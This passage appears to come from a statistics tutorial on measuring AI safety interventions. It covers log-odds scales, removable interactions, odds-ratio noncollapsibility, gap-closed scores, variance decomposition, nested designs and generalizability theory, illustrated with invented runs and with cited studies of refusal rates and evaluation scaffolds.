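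Switching to log-odds is only a partial fix, because log-odds are very noisy near a floor. With $n$ test prompts, the standard error of a measured log-odds is roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For 400 prompts, that is 0.1 at a rate of 50% and 0.5 at a rate of 1%, where the estimate rests on about four bad responses. At 0% the log-odds is minus infinity. Analysts often add half a response to each count to get a finite number, but then going from zero bad responses to one triples the estimated odds.

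### Interactions that no rescaling can remove

In *On interpretation of interactions*, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) worked out which interactions depend on the scale. He imagined a memory experiment in which the rate of correct answers fell faster over time in one condition than in another. The researcher measures this rate but wants to know about the quality of the stored information. Loftus drew four possible rising curves relating quality to the rate. With two of the curves, quality also fell faster in the same condition. With the third, it fell equally fast in both, and with the fourth, it fell faster in the other condition.

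All four curves are monotone rescalings, which stretch or squeeze parts of a scale without changing the order of the values. In a 2×2 table, a monotone rescaling can remove an interaction unless the results cross, meaning that the order of one factor's levels depends on the level of the other. Each simple effect covers an interval on the scale. The intervals from 50% to 30% and from 10% to 4.5% don't overlap, so a rescaling can lengthen the lower one until the two match, and log-odds very nearly does so. If two intervals partly overlap, a rescaling can adjust the parts they don't share. This fails if the effects go in opposite directions. It also fails if one interval lies inside the other, because the outer one will always be longer.

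In the sixteen invented runs, the effects go in opposite directions: from 40% to 20% in mixture A and from 30% to 40% in mixture B. The changes in log-odds are −0.98 and +0.44, and any other monotone scale would also give one fall and one rise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a real example from testing finished models through a "map-reduce" program, which splits each question into parts and then combines the answers. On the same questions about sycophancy, the program lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

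In Lu and colleagues' experiment, preference optimisation lowered refusals from 89.5% to about 57% in the web-text branch and from 88.2% to about 64% in the safety-text branch. Refusals fell in both branches, so the interaction doesn't change the sign of preference optimisation's effect. But the web-text branch started higher and ended lower, so its fall covers the whole range of the safety-text branch's fall, and no order-preserving rescaling can make the two equal. This conclusion depends on the 1.3-point gap at the start. If the safety-text branch really began slightly higher, a rescaling could remove the interaction, though it would have to stretch a tiny part of the scale enormously.

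Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011, *On the interpretation of removable interactions*) call such cases "borderline nonremovable" when two of the results are equal. They recommend matching groups on their starting scores, because a difference that appears after an equal start is hard to attribute to the scale. Lu and colleagues' branches were nearly matched in this way. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues also warn that two groups can seem equal because a test is too easy or too hard for both. Of 66 significant 2×2 interactions in the 2008 volume of a journal on ageing, they classified only four as clearly nonremovable.

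Larger tables allow a stricter check. Loftus gives this invented example, in which no two rows or columns change order:

| | Column a | Column b | Column c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row r | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Row q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Row p | 10% | 35% | 55% |

If a monotone rescaling removed the interaction, every rescaled cell would be the sum of a row value and a column value. Since 70% is more than 65%, $r + b > q + c$. Since 45% is more than 35%, $q + a > p + b$. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling $b$ and $q$ gives $r + a > p + c$. But the table has 50% for the $r + a$ cell and 55% for the $p + c$ cell, so no monotone rescaling can remove this interaction. A lab that tested three amounts of safety data in each of three mixtures could apply the same check, allowing for noise in the nine rates.

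Removable interactions can matter too. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) points out that a researcher who accepted only reversals as evidence would overlook important differences in size. Wagenmakers and colleagues don't object to interpreting a removable interaction on the scale of the observed data, only to treating it as evidence about an underlying process. If an intervention reduces misbehaviour by 20 points in one setting and 5.5 in another, the difference in the number of bad answers is real, but it doesn't show that the intervention changed the model's tendencies more in the first setting.

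### Averages that disagree about the sign

Changing the scale can also change the sign of the average effect. Suppose misbehaviour falls from 50% to 40% in one setting and rises from 1% to 5% in another, and both settings get equal weight.

| | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 40% | −10 | −0.41 |
| 1% → 5% | +4 | +1.65 |
| Mean | −3 | +0.62 |

On average, the intervention reduces misbehaviour in percentage points but increases it in log-odds. Both results are correct, because percentage points weight every additional bad answer equally, while log-odds give much more weight to a fivefold increase in a rare behaviour. The averages can disagree like this only if the intervention helps in one setting and hurts in the other. If it helped in both, the average would be an improvement on every monotone scale.

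The log-odds average is also sensitive to small changes in counts here. If each rate came from 400 responses, the 1% would be four bad responses. With two instead of four, the mean change in log-odds would be +0.97 rather than +0.62, while the mean change in points would move only from −3 to −2.75.

For the sixteen runs, the average effect at equal weights is negative on both scales, at −5 points and −0.27 in log-odds. The average is zero when mixture A has a weight of 33⅓% on the points scale or about 31% on the log-odds scale, so the choice of scale would change the sign of the average effect only for a lab whose weight on mixture A is between those values.

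### Why odds ratios do not average simply

Odds ratios have a further peculiarity, which appears even when there is no interaction. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, give the example of a drug that causes a side effect. A quarter of the patients are men, whose risk rises from 50% to 75%. The rest are women, whose risk rises from 25% to 50%. The odds triple in both groups. The overall risk without the drug is $0.25 \times 50 + 0.75 \times 25 = 31.25\%$, and with it $0.25 \times 75 + 0.75 \times 50 = 56.25\%$. The overall odds ratio is therefore

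$$\frac{0.5625/0.4375}{0.3125/0.6875} \approx 2.83$$

The overall odds ratio is 2.83 even though it is 3 in both groups, because odds are a curved function of the rate. Averaging rates and then converting the average to odds gives a different result from converting first. The gap can be much larger. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes a population in which the odds ratio is about 0.17 in each of two groups and 0.26 overall. By contrast, the overall difference in points is always the average of the group differences, weighted by group size. The overall ratio of rates is also a weighted average of the group ratios if the weights take account of each group's starting rate.

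Statisticians call a measure with this property noncollapsible. *Making apples from oranges* explains that, even in an ideal randomised trial, adding a variable that predicts the outcome changes the odds ratio for the treatment. A researcher who adds the data mixture to a logistic regression may therefore see the intervention's coefficient grow, even though the design was perfectly balanced and the intervention has the same odds ratio in every mixture. Two papers can report different odds ratios only because they adjusted for different variables.

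In the earlier example with both falls and rises, the direction of the average effect depends on whether the rates are averaged before or after converting to log-odds. Averaging the log-odds changes and converting back gives an odds ratio of 1.86. Averaging the rates first gives 25.5% without the intervention and 22.5% with it, for an odds ratio of 0.85. The 0.85 describes the whole set of runs, while the 1.86 describes a typical setting when each counts equally on the log-odds scale.

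### The share of the gap closed

Some recent alignment research uses another scale, the share of the gap closed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. They scored each method on each benchmark by

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

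where the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A result of 0 means no change, 1 means perfection and a negative number means the model got worse. If the score is the share of good answers, the formula reduces to the relative fall in misbehaviour, or one minus the ratio of rates. The falls from 50% to 30% and from 10% to 4.5% close 40% and 55% of the gap.

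This scale makes improvements comparable across benchmarks with different starting points, but it doesn't show how much misbehaviour is left. A method that closes 82% of the gap leaves 14.4% bad answers if the model started at 80%, and 2.7% if it started at 15%. The scale is also asymmetric. An improvement cannot exceed 100%, but a rise in misbehaviour from 1% to 5% scores −400%.

Noise grows relative to the remaining gap as the baseline approaches the optimum. With 200 test questions, about the average in this study, a score near 0.9 has a standard error of about two points, which is a fifth of the gap. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. They set the upper limit to leave room for improvement and the lower limit to exclude tasks the model might lack the ability to do.

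The agents' scoring rule combined benchmarks by taking the geometric mean (the $K$th root of the product of $K$ results), which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. If a lab treated the two mixtures in the sixteen runs as two benchmarks, the intervention would close 50% of the gap in A and −33% in B. The arithmetic mean is +8%, but the scoring rule would give zero. The rule is sensible for finding methods that help everywhere, but it is misleading as an estimate of an average effect because it gives the same zero to slight harm on one benchmark and to severe harm on all of them.

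Gap scores from different studies may also have different endpoints. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had recovered 97% of a "performance gap" in training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, compared with 23% for two human researchers. According to The Decoder, 0 on that scale means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its own full capability. The best method against reward hacking in Chen and colleagues' study closed 96% of a gap, but that gap ended at a perfect score, so the two percentages are hardly comparable.

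### Choosing the scale by the decision

The absolute rate is the right scale for expected harm. If users send a million requests in each setting, cutting the rate of bad answers from 50% to 30% prevents 200,000 of them, and cutting it from 10% to 4.5% prevents 55,000, whatever the odds ratios. Gringras reports the map-reduce program's average effect on this scale, as a 7.3-point loss of safety, or one additional unsafe answer for about every 14 questions.

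Berrington de González and Cox show how the choice of scale can settle a practical question. In a study of lung cancer, smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 10.2, and the two together multiplied it by 43.1. If the risks multiplied, the joint figure would be about 221, so there is a large interaction on that scale. If the extra risks added up, it would be 30.9, and the data were consistent with that. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special stop-smoking programme. That depended on how many cancers stopping smoking would prevent, and on the additive scale it prevented about as many among asbestos workers as among anyone else.

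Ratios and log-odds are better for comparing mechanisms or predicting what will happen at a new starting rate. Colnet and colleagues discuss a blood-pressure treatment that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in both moderate-risk and low-risk patients. The constant ratio suggests the treatment works in much the same way in both groups. A doctor deciding whom to treat still needs the absolute numbers, which are one stroke prevented for every 13 moderate-risk patients treated and one for every 167 low-risk patients.

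The best ratio to use depends on how the intervention works. If a safety stage stops a fixed share of the bad answers a model would otherwise have given, the ratio of misbehaviour rates will be constant. If it spoils a fixed share of the good answers, the ratio of good-behaviour rates will be constant. If it shifts a threshold, as in the temptation model, log-odds are the better choice.

Suppose the lab has seen only the fall from 50% to 30%, and its next model misbehaves on 20% of prompts. If the effect is constant in percentage points, the intervention will eliminate misbehaviour entirely. If the ratio of rates is constant, the rate will fall to 12%, and if the odds ratio is constant, it will fall to 9.7%. For a model that starts at 10%, the first assumption gives an impossible −10%, and the other two give 6% and 4.5%. The lab could test the intervention at several starting rates to find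 which scale predicts best, then convert the prediction back into points before deciding whether the safety stage is worth its cost.

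## How a variance decomposition is computed

Once a lab has chosen a scale, it can use an analysis of variance (ANOVA) to measure how much of the spread in its results each factor accounts for. ANOVA splits the total variance into a part for each factor, a part for each interaction and a remainder. Dividing a part by the total gives its variance share.

### Two factors and four cells

In the sixteen invented runs, the cell means are 40 and 20 in mixture A, without and with the intervention, and 30 and 40 in mixture B. The mean of all four is 32.5. Write $\bar{y}_{ij}$ for the mean of the cell with intervention level $i$ and mixture $j$, with a dot for a subscript that one averages over. Each cell's distance from the overall mean is then a sum:

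$$\bar{y}_{ij} - \bar{y}_{..} = (\bar{y}_{i.} - \bar{y}_{..}) + (\bar{y}_{.j} - \bar{y}_{..}) + (\bar{y}_{ij} - \bar{y}_{i.} - \bar{y}_{.j} + \bar{y}_{..})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the intervention, and the second is the effect of the mixture. The last is the interaction, which is what remains unexplained after adding those two effects.

| Cell | Mean | Distance from 32.5 | Intervention | Mixture | Interaction |
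|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without, A | 40 | +7.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | +7.5 |
| With, A | 20 | −12.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| Without, B | 30 | −2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| With, B | 40 | +7.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 | +7.5 |
| Sum of squares | | 275 | 25 | 25 | 225 |

The shares are therefore 9% for the intervention, 9% for the mixture and 82% for the interaction. The three sums of squares add up to the total because the design is balanced, so multiplying any two of the last three columns row by row gives products that sum to zero. In a 2×2 table, each sum of squares is also the square of an effect the lab already has: −5 for the intervention, +5 for the mixture and 15 for the interaction, on the convention that halves the interaction.

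These shares describe the variation between cells. The total variation between runs is four times the sums of squares between cells, because each cell holds four runs, plus the squared distances of the runs from their cell means, which add up to 128. That gives 100 + 100 + 900 + 128 = 1,228, so the shares are 8%, 8% and 73%, with 10% for differences within cells.

### First-order and total shares

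The same split works for any number of factors. If $Y$ is the outcome and $X_1, \dots, X_k$ are independent inputs, the functional decomposition writes $Y$ as a constant, plus a term for each input, plus a term for each pair, and so on. The variances of these terms add up to the variance of $Y$. Two standard summaries, called Sobol indices, are the first-order share $S_i$ and the total share $S_{Ti}$:

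$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i])}{\text{Var}(Y)} \qquad\qquad S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{\sim i}])}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $X_{\sim i}$ means every input except $X_i$. For a model with three inputs, the first input's total share is $S_1 + S_{12} + S_{13} + S_{123}$, which includes every interaction that involves it.

A factor's first-order share is the fraction by which the variance would shrink, on average, if someone fixed that factor. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) derives this reading from the formula, and the example confirms it. If the four cells are equally likely, the variance is 275/4 = 68.75. Without the intervention, the remaining cells are 40 and 30, with a variance of 25. With it, they are 20 and 40, with a variance of 100. The average of these two variances is 62.5, which is 6.25 less than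 the original variance, and 6.25/68.75 ≈ 0.09. The reduction is only an average, and a lab that adopted the intervention everywhere would see the variance rise from 68.75 to 100.

A factor's total share is the fraction of the total variance that would remain, on average, if someone fixed every other factor. Turning the intervention on and off gives a variance of 100 in mixture A and 25 in mixture B. The average remaining variance is again 62.5, so the intervention's total share is 62.5/68.75 = 0.91.

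*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains how to interpret the two shares together. An input with a low total share can be left at a default value. If the two shares are close, the input hardly interacts with the others, and a large gap means strong interactions. The gap between 0.09 and 0.91 is therefore a clear sign of strong interaction. The mixture has the same shares, so the two total shares add up to 1.82, which exceeds 1 because both include the interaction.

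Few people compute the whole decomposition when there are many factors. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) advises against estimating interactions among more than two factors, because they take a lot of computation to estimate and are hard to interpret. The total share still includes these interactions even when they aren't estimated separately.

All of this requires independent inputs, which *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) calls a major limitation. A planned experiment can meet this condition by using every combination equally often, but a collection of past runs usually doesn't. Suppose a lab used an intervention in 80% of its runs on mixture A and 20% of its runs on mixture B, with equally many runs on each mixture. If the intervention has no effect and the mixture completely determines the result, the formula gives the mixture a first-order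 share of 100%. But it also gives the intervention a share of 36%, because knowing whether a run used the intervention helps predict its mixture.

### One run per cell

The lab could measure the spread within cells only because it trained several runs in each. If it had trained one run per cell and got 40, 20, 30 and 40, the table would look the same and the interaction's share would still be 82%, but part or all of that share could be noise.

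To see why, divide a sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent differences that go into it. The result is a mean square. With $a$ levels of one factor, $b$ levels of the other and one observation per cell, LibreTexts' *Two-Factor ANOVA model with n = 1 (no replication)* gives the expected mean square of the interaction as

$$\mathbb{E}(MS_{AB}) = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sum_i \sum_j (\alpha\beta)_{ij}^2}{(a-1)(b-1)}$$

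where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $(\alpha\beta)_{ij}$ is the true interaction in each cell. The four runs supply one number, 225, for the sum of the two terms. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 15 points, noise alone would produce 225 on average. The full set of sixteen runs suggests a standard deviation of about 3.3, for which noise alone would produce about 11, but a lab with four runs has no way to know that.

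A common workaround is to assume there is no interaction and treat its mean square as noise, but that is a poor assumption when the question is whether an average effect hides an interaction. Tukey's test for additivity assumes less. It tests only for an interaction proportional to the product of the two main effects and uses the rest of the interaction sum of squares to measure noise. In LibreTexts' example, on insurance premiums in cities of three sizes and two regions, this kind of interaction accounted for 87.1 of the 100 units in that sum of squares, but the p-value was still 0.23 because only one degree of freedom remained for the noise. In a 2×2 table none remains, so the test is impossible.

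Larger studies have the same problem with their highest-order interaction. The factors in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) were the classroom transcript, the rating task, the language model that did the rating and the prompt style. The analysis could separate the two-way and three-way interactions, but it could not separate the four-way interaction from noise, and Hardy and Kim label that term as a mixture of the two.

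For a question about training, a repeat has to be a new training run, not another test of the same model. If seed is a factor, a study with one run for each seed and arm has only one run per cell. The lab's comparison of starting points A1 and A4 had this problem.

### Crossed and nested factors

More runs don't help if the design never crosses the two factors. Montana State University's *Nested Designs and Nested Factorial Designs* describes a factory with five machines, each with four heads that produced glass parts. An engineer measured the strain in four parts from each head. She analysed the data as a crossed design with five machines and four heads, but head 1 on machine A and head 1 on machine B were different pieces of equipment, so she had tested twenty heads nested within the machines.

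The correct, nested analysis gives a sum of squares of 282.9 for differences between heads on the same machine. The crossed analysis splits this into 46.5 for "head" and 236.4 for an interaction between head and machine. Neither number is meaningful, because renumbering the heads on one machine would change both. The degrees of freedom are split in the same artificial way. Penn State's *Nested Treatment Design* notes that the nested factor has as many degrees of freedom as the crossed factor and its interaction combined, here 15 = 3 + 12.

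Seeds have the same relation to data mixtures. If a seed $s$ could occur in several mixtures $m$, one could write

$$y_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + (\alpha\beta)_{ms}$$

and ask whether some seeds are good everywhere ($\beta_s$) or only with certain data ($(\alpha\beta)_{ms}$). When each seed occurs in one mixture, the data contain only the sum of these two terms, and the variance between seeds within a mixture is

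$$\sigma^2_{s(m)} = \sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{ms}$$

No analysis can recover the two parts from their sum, however many seeds the lab adds.

Using seeds 1, 2 and 3 in every mixture probably doesn't make the design crossed in any useful sense. Chang and colleagues found that two pretraining runs on the same data were no more alike when they shared initial weights or data order, so there is little reason to expect seed 1 to have the same effect in two different mixtures. A crossed design needs something that several mixtures can actually share, such as a partly trained checkpoint. Lu and colleagues copied one checkpoint and trained the copies on different text. If a lab did this from several checkpoints, with repeated runs for each combination of checkpoint and mixture, it could measure the interaction between the two.

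The sixteen runs combine both arrangements. Each of the eight starting points belongs to one mixture, but each occurs both with and without the intervention. The spread within cells therefore splits once more:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Mixture | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Intervention × mixture | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Starting point within mixture | 48 | 6 | 8 |
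| Intervention × starting point, plus noise | 80 | 6 | 13.3 |

### Variance components and mixed models

The factors so far have been fixed, meaning that their levels are the ones the lab cares about. If the levels are a sample from many, the factor is random, and the quantity of interest is the variance among all the levels that could have been drawn, called a variance component. A mixed model contains both fixed and random factors. The mean square for a random factor does not estimate the variance component directly, because it also includes variation from the layers below. For example, the averages for eight starting points would differ even if the starting point had no effect, because runs differ. Subtracting the mean square of the layer below and dividing the result by the number of runs behind each average gives an estimate of the component.

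In the table, this gives an estimated variance of (8 − 13.3)/2 = −2.7 for the shift that a starting point adds to both arms. A variance can't be negative, so the lab would report zero. Negative estimates are common when a component is small and there are few levels, and they don't prove that the component is exactly zero.

If the mixture is treated as random, the intervention's expected mean square includes the interaction between the two, as the formulas in Johns Hopkins' *Nested and Higher Order Designs* show. One should therefore compare the intervention's mean square of 100 with the interaction's mean square of 900, rather than with the much smaller mean square for noise. This ratio of 1 to 9 is the square of the ratio in Nelder's comparison, where an effect of 5 points is one third of its standard error of 15.

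A variance component is hard to estimate from a few levels. With normally distributed data, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from two values runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it. The lab can say almost nothing about how much mixtures vary in general, even though it can say a lot about mixtures A and B.

### The variance split in 150 models

Chang and colleagues had a better basis for such an estimate because they used 25 data mixtures (which they call "data recipes"), with three pretraining runs per mixture and two post-training seeds per run. They split the variance in the models' overall failure rates into three nested layers.

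| Layer | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run within recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed within run | 19% | 11–37% |

These figures include a correction for errors by the automatic judge that labelled the answers. Without it, the shares are 51%, 31% and 18%, and the published standard deviations and standard errors make it possible to retrace the calculation. In squared percentage points, the mean squares must have been close to these:

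| Layer | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 24 | 92.5 | $\sigma_P^2 + 2\sigma_B^2 + 6\sigma_R^2$ | (92.5 − 19.3)/6 = 12.2 |
| Pretraining run | 50 | 19.3 | $\sigma_P^2 + 2\sigma_B^2$ | (19.3 − 4.4)/2 ≈ 7.5 |
| Post-training seed | 75 | 4.4 | $\sigma_P^2$ | 4.4 |

Without the subtractions, dividing the raw sums of squares by their total, as in the 2×2 table, would give about 63%, 27% and 9%. This would count some of the variation between pretraining runs as an effect of the data recipe, because averaging over only three runs does not remove all of that variation.

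The layer for the pretraining run includes variation from the initial weights, the data order and the hardware's rounding errors. It also includes any interaction between seed and recipe, for the reason given above. The lowest layer includes variation from the order of the post-training examples, any other randomness in post-training and any tendency of a post-training seed to work better with one base model than another. It also includes the noise from sampling the models' answers, but this has a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, compared with 2.1 for the layer as a whole.

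Most of the width of the intervals seems to come from a single recipe, whose training data consisted of the 3% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest. By the judge's labels, its models failed on 66.4% of prompts, compared with 52.8% for the average recipe and 57.6% for the next highest. This recipe accounts for half of the sum of squares between recipes. Leaving it out while holding the other two components fixed lowers the share of variance due to recipe from 51% to about 27%.

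The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 25 recipes with replacement from the original 25 and recomputes the shares. About 36% of the draws miss the unusual recipe. About 26% include it at least twice, and with two copies the recipe share is around 60%. A share of 49% therefore describes these 25 recipes fairly well, but another 25 could easily give a very different one. The intervals for the lower layers are also wide, because the shares must add up to 100% and a large recipe component reduces the other shares. The difference between the pretraining-run and post-training-seed components is 3.1 squared points, with an interval from −0.6 to 6.9, so Chang and colleagues don't claim that the pretraining run matters more than the post-training seed for this rate.

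The split also changes with the outcome. This table lists the shares for data recipe, pretraining run and post-training seed, in that order, and gives standard deviations in percentage points.

| Prompts and judge | Standard deviations | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests, main judge | 3.5 / 2.7 / 2.1 | 51% / 31% / 18% |
| Disguised harmful requests, second judge | 1.7 / 2.4 / 1.8 | 23% / 49% / 28% |
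| Harmless requests, main judge | 1.6 / 4.1 / 1.9 | 12% / 72% / 16% |

With the second judge, the pretraining run's share of the variance rises from 31% to 49%, even though its standard deviation falls slightly, because the recipes differ much less in that judge's scores. On harmless requests, which test how often a model refuses unnecessarily, the variation between pretraining runs is itself larger.

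*GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech models, similarly found that the early stage of training contributed more variance than the late stage. The first stage trains an encoder that turns sound into units, and the second trains a language model on those units. The experiment used eight encoder seeds for each of five training recipes, with one language-model run per encoder and layer, so the variance between runs came from both stages. The study estimated the encoder variance by subtracting the variance between nominally identical language-model runs. The encoder variance was larger than the language-model variance on every reported measure.

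### Using the components to plan an experiment

Variance components are more useful than shares for deciding what to repeat. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores, does this in two steps. A first study estimates the components, and a second calculation predicts how precise an average would be with other numbers of conditions. For a data recipe's mean failure rate, with $n_B$ pretraining runs and $n_P$ post-training seeds for each, Chang and colleagues use

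$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\, n_P}$$

| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds for each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.69 |

Two models from separate pretraining runs give a better estimate than four models from a single run. The number of post-training seeds appears only in the second term, so adding seeds cannot bring the standard error below $\sigma_B/\sqrt{n_B}$. To get a standard error of 1 point, a lab would need at least eight pretraining runs, or twelve with one post-training seed per run. Repeating the post-training is still worth considering because it costs much less than another pretraining run.

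The calculation extends to crossed factors, and Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated ratings. Three language models rate 120 short texts, using four wordings of the instructions and five repeats of each combination. The aim is to tell the texts apart, so the variance between texts, $\sigma_p^2$, is the signal. What gets in the way is anything that changes their order:

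$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{pq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pqm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_q n_m n_r}$$

Here $q$ stands for the wording, $m$ for the model and $r$ for the repeat. The formula omits the effect of a wording that lowers every rating equally, because that doesn't change the order of the texts. This effect would matter if the lab cared about the absolute score, and a second formula covers that case. The generalizability coefficient is $\sigma_p^2/(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_\delta^2)$, and values near 1 are better.

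| Wordings × models × repeats | Ratings per text | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Repeating the same rating five times helps least, although most studies report this check. The repeats agree closely, at about 0.93, because they share the peculiarities of one model and one wording. Adding models helps most, because the interaction between text and model is the largest source of error. If a researcher wants to use only these three models, they become a fixed factor. Their shared judgement then counts as signal, and the coefficient for the last design rises from 0.93 to 0.98, but the claim covers only those models. Three models are also too few to estimate the component for their overall severity precisely. Kishore's estimate is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

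*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies the theory to trained agents. The study compared a network that has a memory with one that doesn't, in a simulated grid world, using the same 30 training seeds for both. Every agent played the same maps several times, so seed and map were crossed and the repeats could separate their interaction from noise. For an average over $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ repeats, the variance in such a design is

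$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}$$

The map term matters only for claims about new maps. When both networks play the same fixed set, a hard map lowers both scores, and its effect cancels in the comparison. The study also ran the whole analysis on the paired differences between the two networks. This decomposition is more relevant for studying an intervention because it splits the variance of the effect instead of the variance of the scores. Its seed component combines the variance of the term $v_s$ introduced earlier with the variance from any training randomness that the seed doesn't control.

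### A mixed model for published results

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, used mixed models to re-examine a published method for fine-tuning a model that summarises news articles. Their basic model for a score is

$$Y = \beta + \beta_c I_c + b_s + \varepsilon$$

where $I_c$ is 1 for the new method and 0 for the baseline, and $b_s$ is a random effect for each test article, since some articles are harder to summarise than others. Fitting the model with and without $\beta_c$ and comparing the likelihoods tests whether the method makes a difference. Mixed models also cope with missing runs, which make the sums of squares in an ordinary ANOVA awkward to interpret.

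When Hagmann and colleagues compared the best version of the new method with the best baseline, the new method won by 44.41 to 44.09 on a measure of word overlap. They then included all 30 combinations of three values of a regularisation strength $\lambda$, two kinds of noise and five seeds, and the new method lost by 42.21 to 44.15. The first comparison gives all the weight to one setting and the second weights the thirty equally. To find out which setting was responsible, they decomposed the variance of the new method's scores:

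| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Article | 55.8% |
| Regularisation strength $\lambda$ | 15.0% |
| Seed | 0.7% |
| Kind of noise | 0.3% |
| Residual | 27.1% |

Among the training choices, $\lambda$ clearly matters most, although its variance component is estimated from only three values of $\lambda$. The paper calls the article's share of the variance the reliability coefficient. It is 55.8%, which is moderate by a common rule of thumb.

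The residual variance is larger than the variance from all the training choices together, but it isn't all noise. This model has no term for an interaction between article and $\lambda$, so the residual includes any such interaction. Hagmann and colleagues therefore fitted another model, with $\lambda$ as a fixed factor and an interaction between $\lambda$ and a property of the article. On a related measure of word overlap, the largest value of $\lambda$ gave the worst summaries, and they were even worse for articles that were easier to read or used rarer words.

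## How variance shares are misread

Even when variance shares are calculated correctly, a factor with a small share can have a strong effect, and its share can be very different in the next experiment. Readers easily miss this because a table of variance shares looks like a ranking of causes.

### Half a percent of the variance

Gringras tested six finished models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. A scaffold is software around a model that manages its calls, for example by adding a critic that reviews each answer. Scaffolds are a factor in evaluation rather than training, but variance shares work the same way for both. The variance decomposition covers 60,112 answers, each scored as safe or unsafe.

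| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

The map-reduce scaffold, which splits each question into parts, lowers the overall safety rate by 7.3 points. A reader who saw only this table might still conclude that scaffolds hardly matter.

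Both numbers are correct. The safety rates are 75.9% for direct use, 75.1% and 75.0% for two of the scaffolds, and 68.6% for map-reduce. The variance of these four rates is about 8.6 squared points. Individual answers vary far more because each scores either 0 or 100. With an overall safety rate of about 73.7%, their variance is 73.7 × 26.3 ≈ 1,940 squared points. Dividing 8.6 by 1,940 gives 0.4%, close to the published share.

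The same thing happens in any analysis of yes-or-no answers. If half the answers come from each arm, the intervention changes the rate by $d$ and the average rate is $\bar{p}$, then the intervention's share is

$$\frac{d^2}{4\,\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

An intervention that cuts misbehaviour from 60% to 40% therefore explains only 4% of the variance. The sixteen invented runs give very different shares depending on what the analyst treats as one observation:

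| One observation is | Intervention | Mixture | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell mean | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| One run's misbehaviour rate | 8% | 8% | 73% |
| One answer to one prompt | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

The effects in points are the same in all three rows, but in the last row the interaction looks negligible, even though it turns a 20-point benefit into a 10-point harm.

The scaffold's share is also small because it reflects only average effects. Map-reduce lowers scores by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and raises them by about 8 on a test of whether models refuse the right requests. On the sycophancy benchmark, it changes scores by +0.4 points on average, but by −16.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 and +18.8 for Llama 4. The decomposition counts these differences as interactions. Adding every interaction that involves the scaffold, including a three-way term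 of about 0.8% that the table leaves in the residual, raises the scaffold's share from 0.5% to about 3.3%. Even 3.3% seems small given that DeepSeek V3.2's TruthfulQA scores differ by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

Gringras warns against concluding from the 0.5% that scaffolds are safe. (The measured losses don't all reflect less safe behaviour either. Map-reduce usually hides the answer options from the model calls that work on each part of a multiple-choice question, and removing the options can change a score by itself.)

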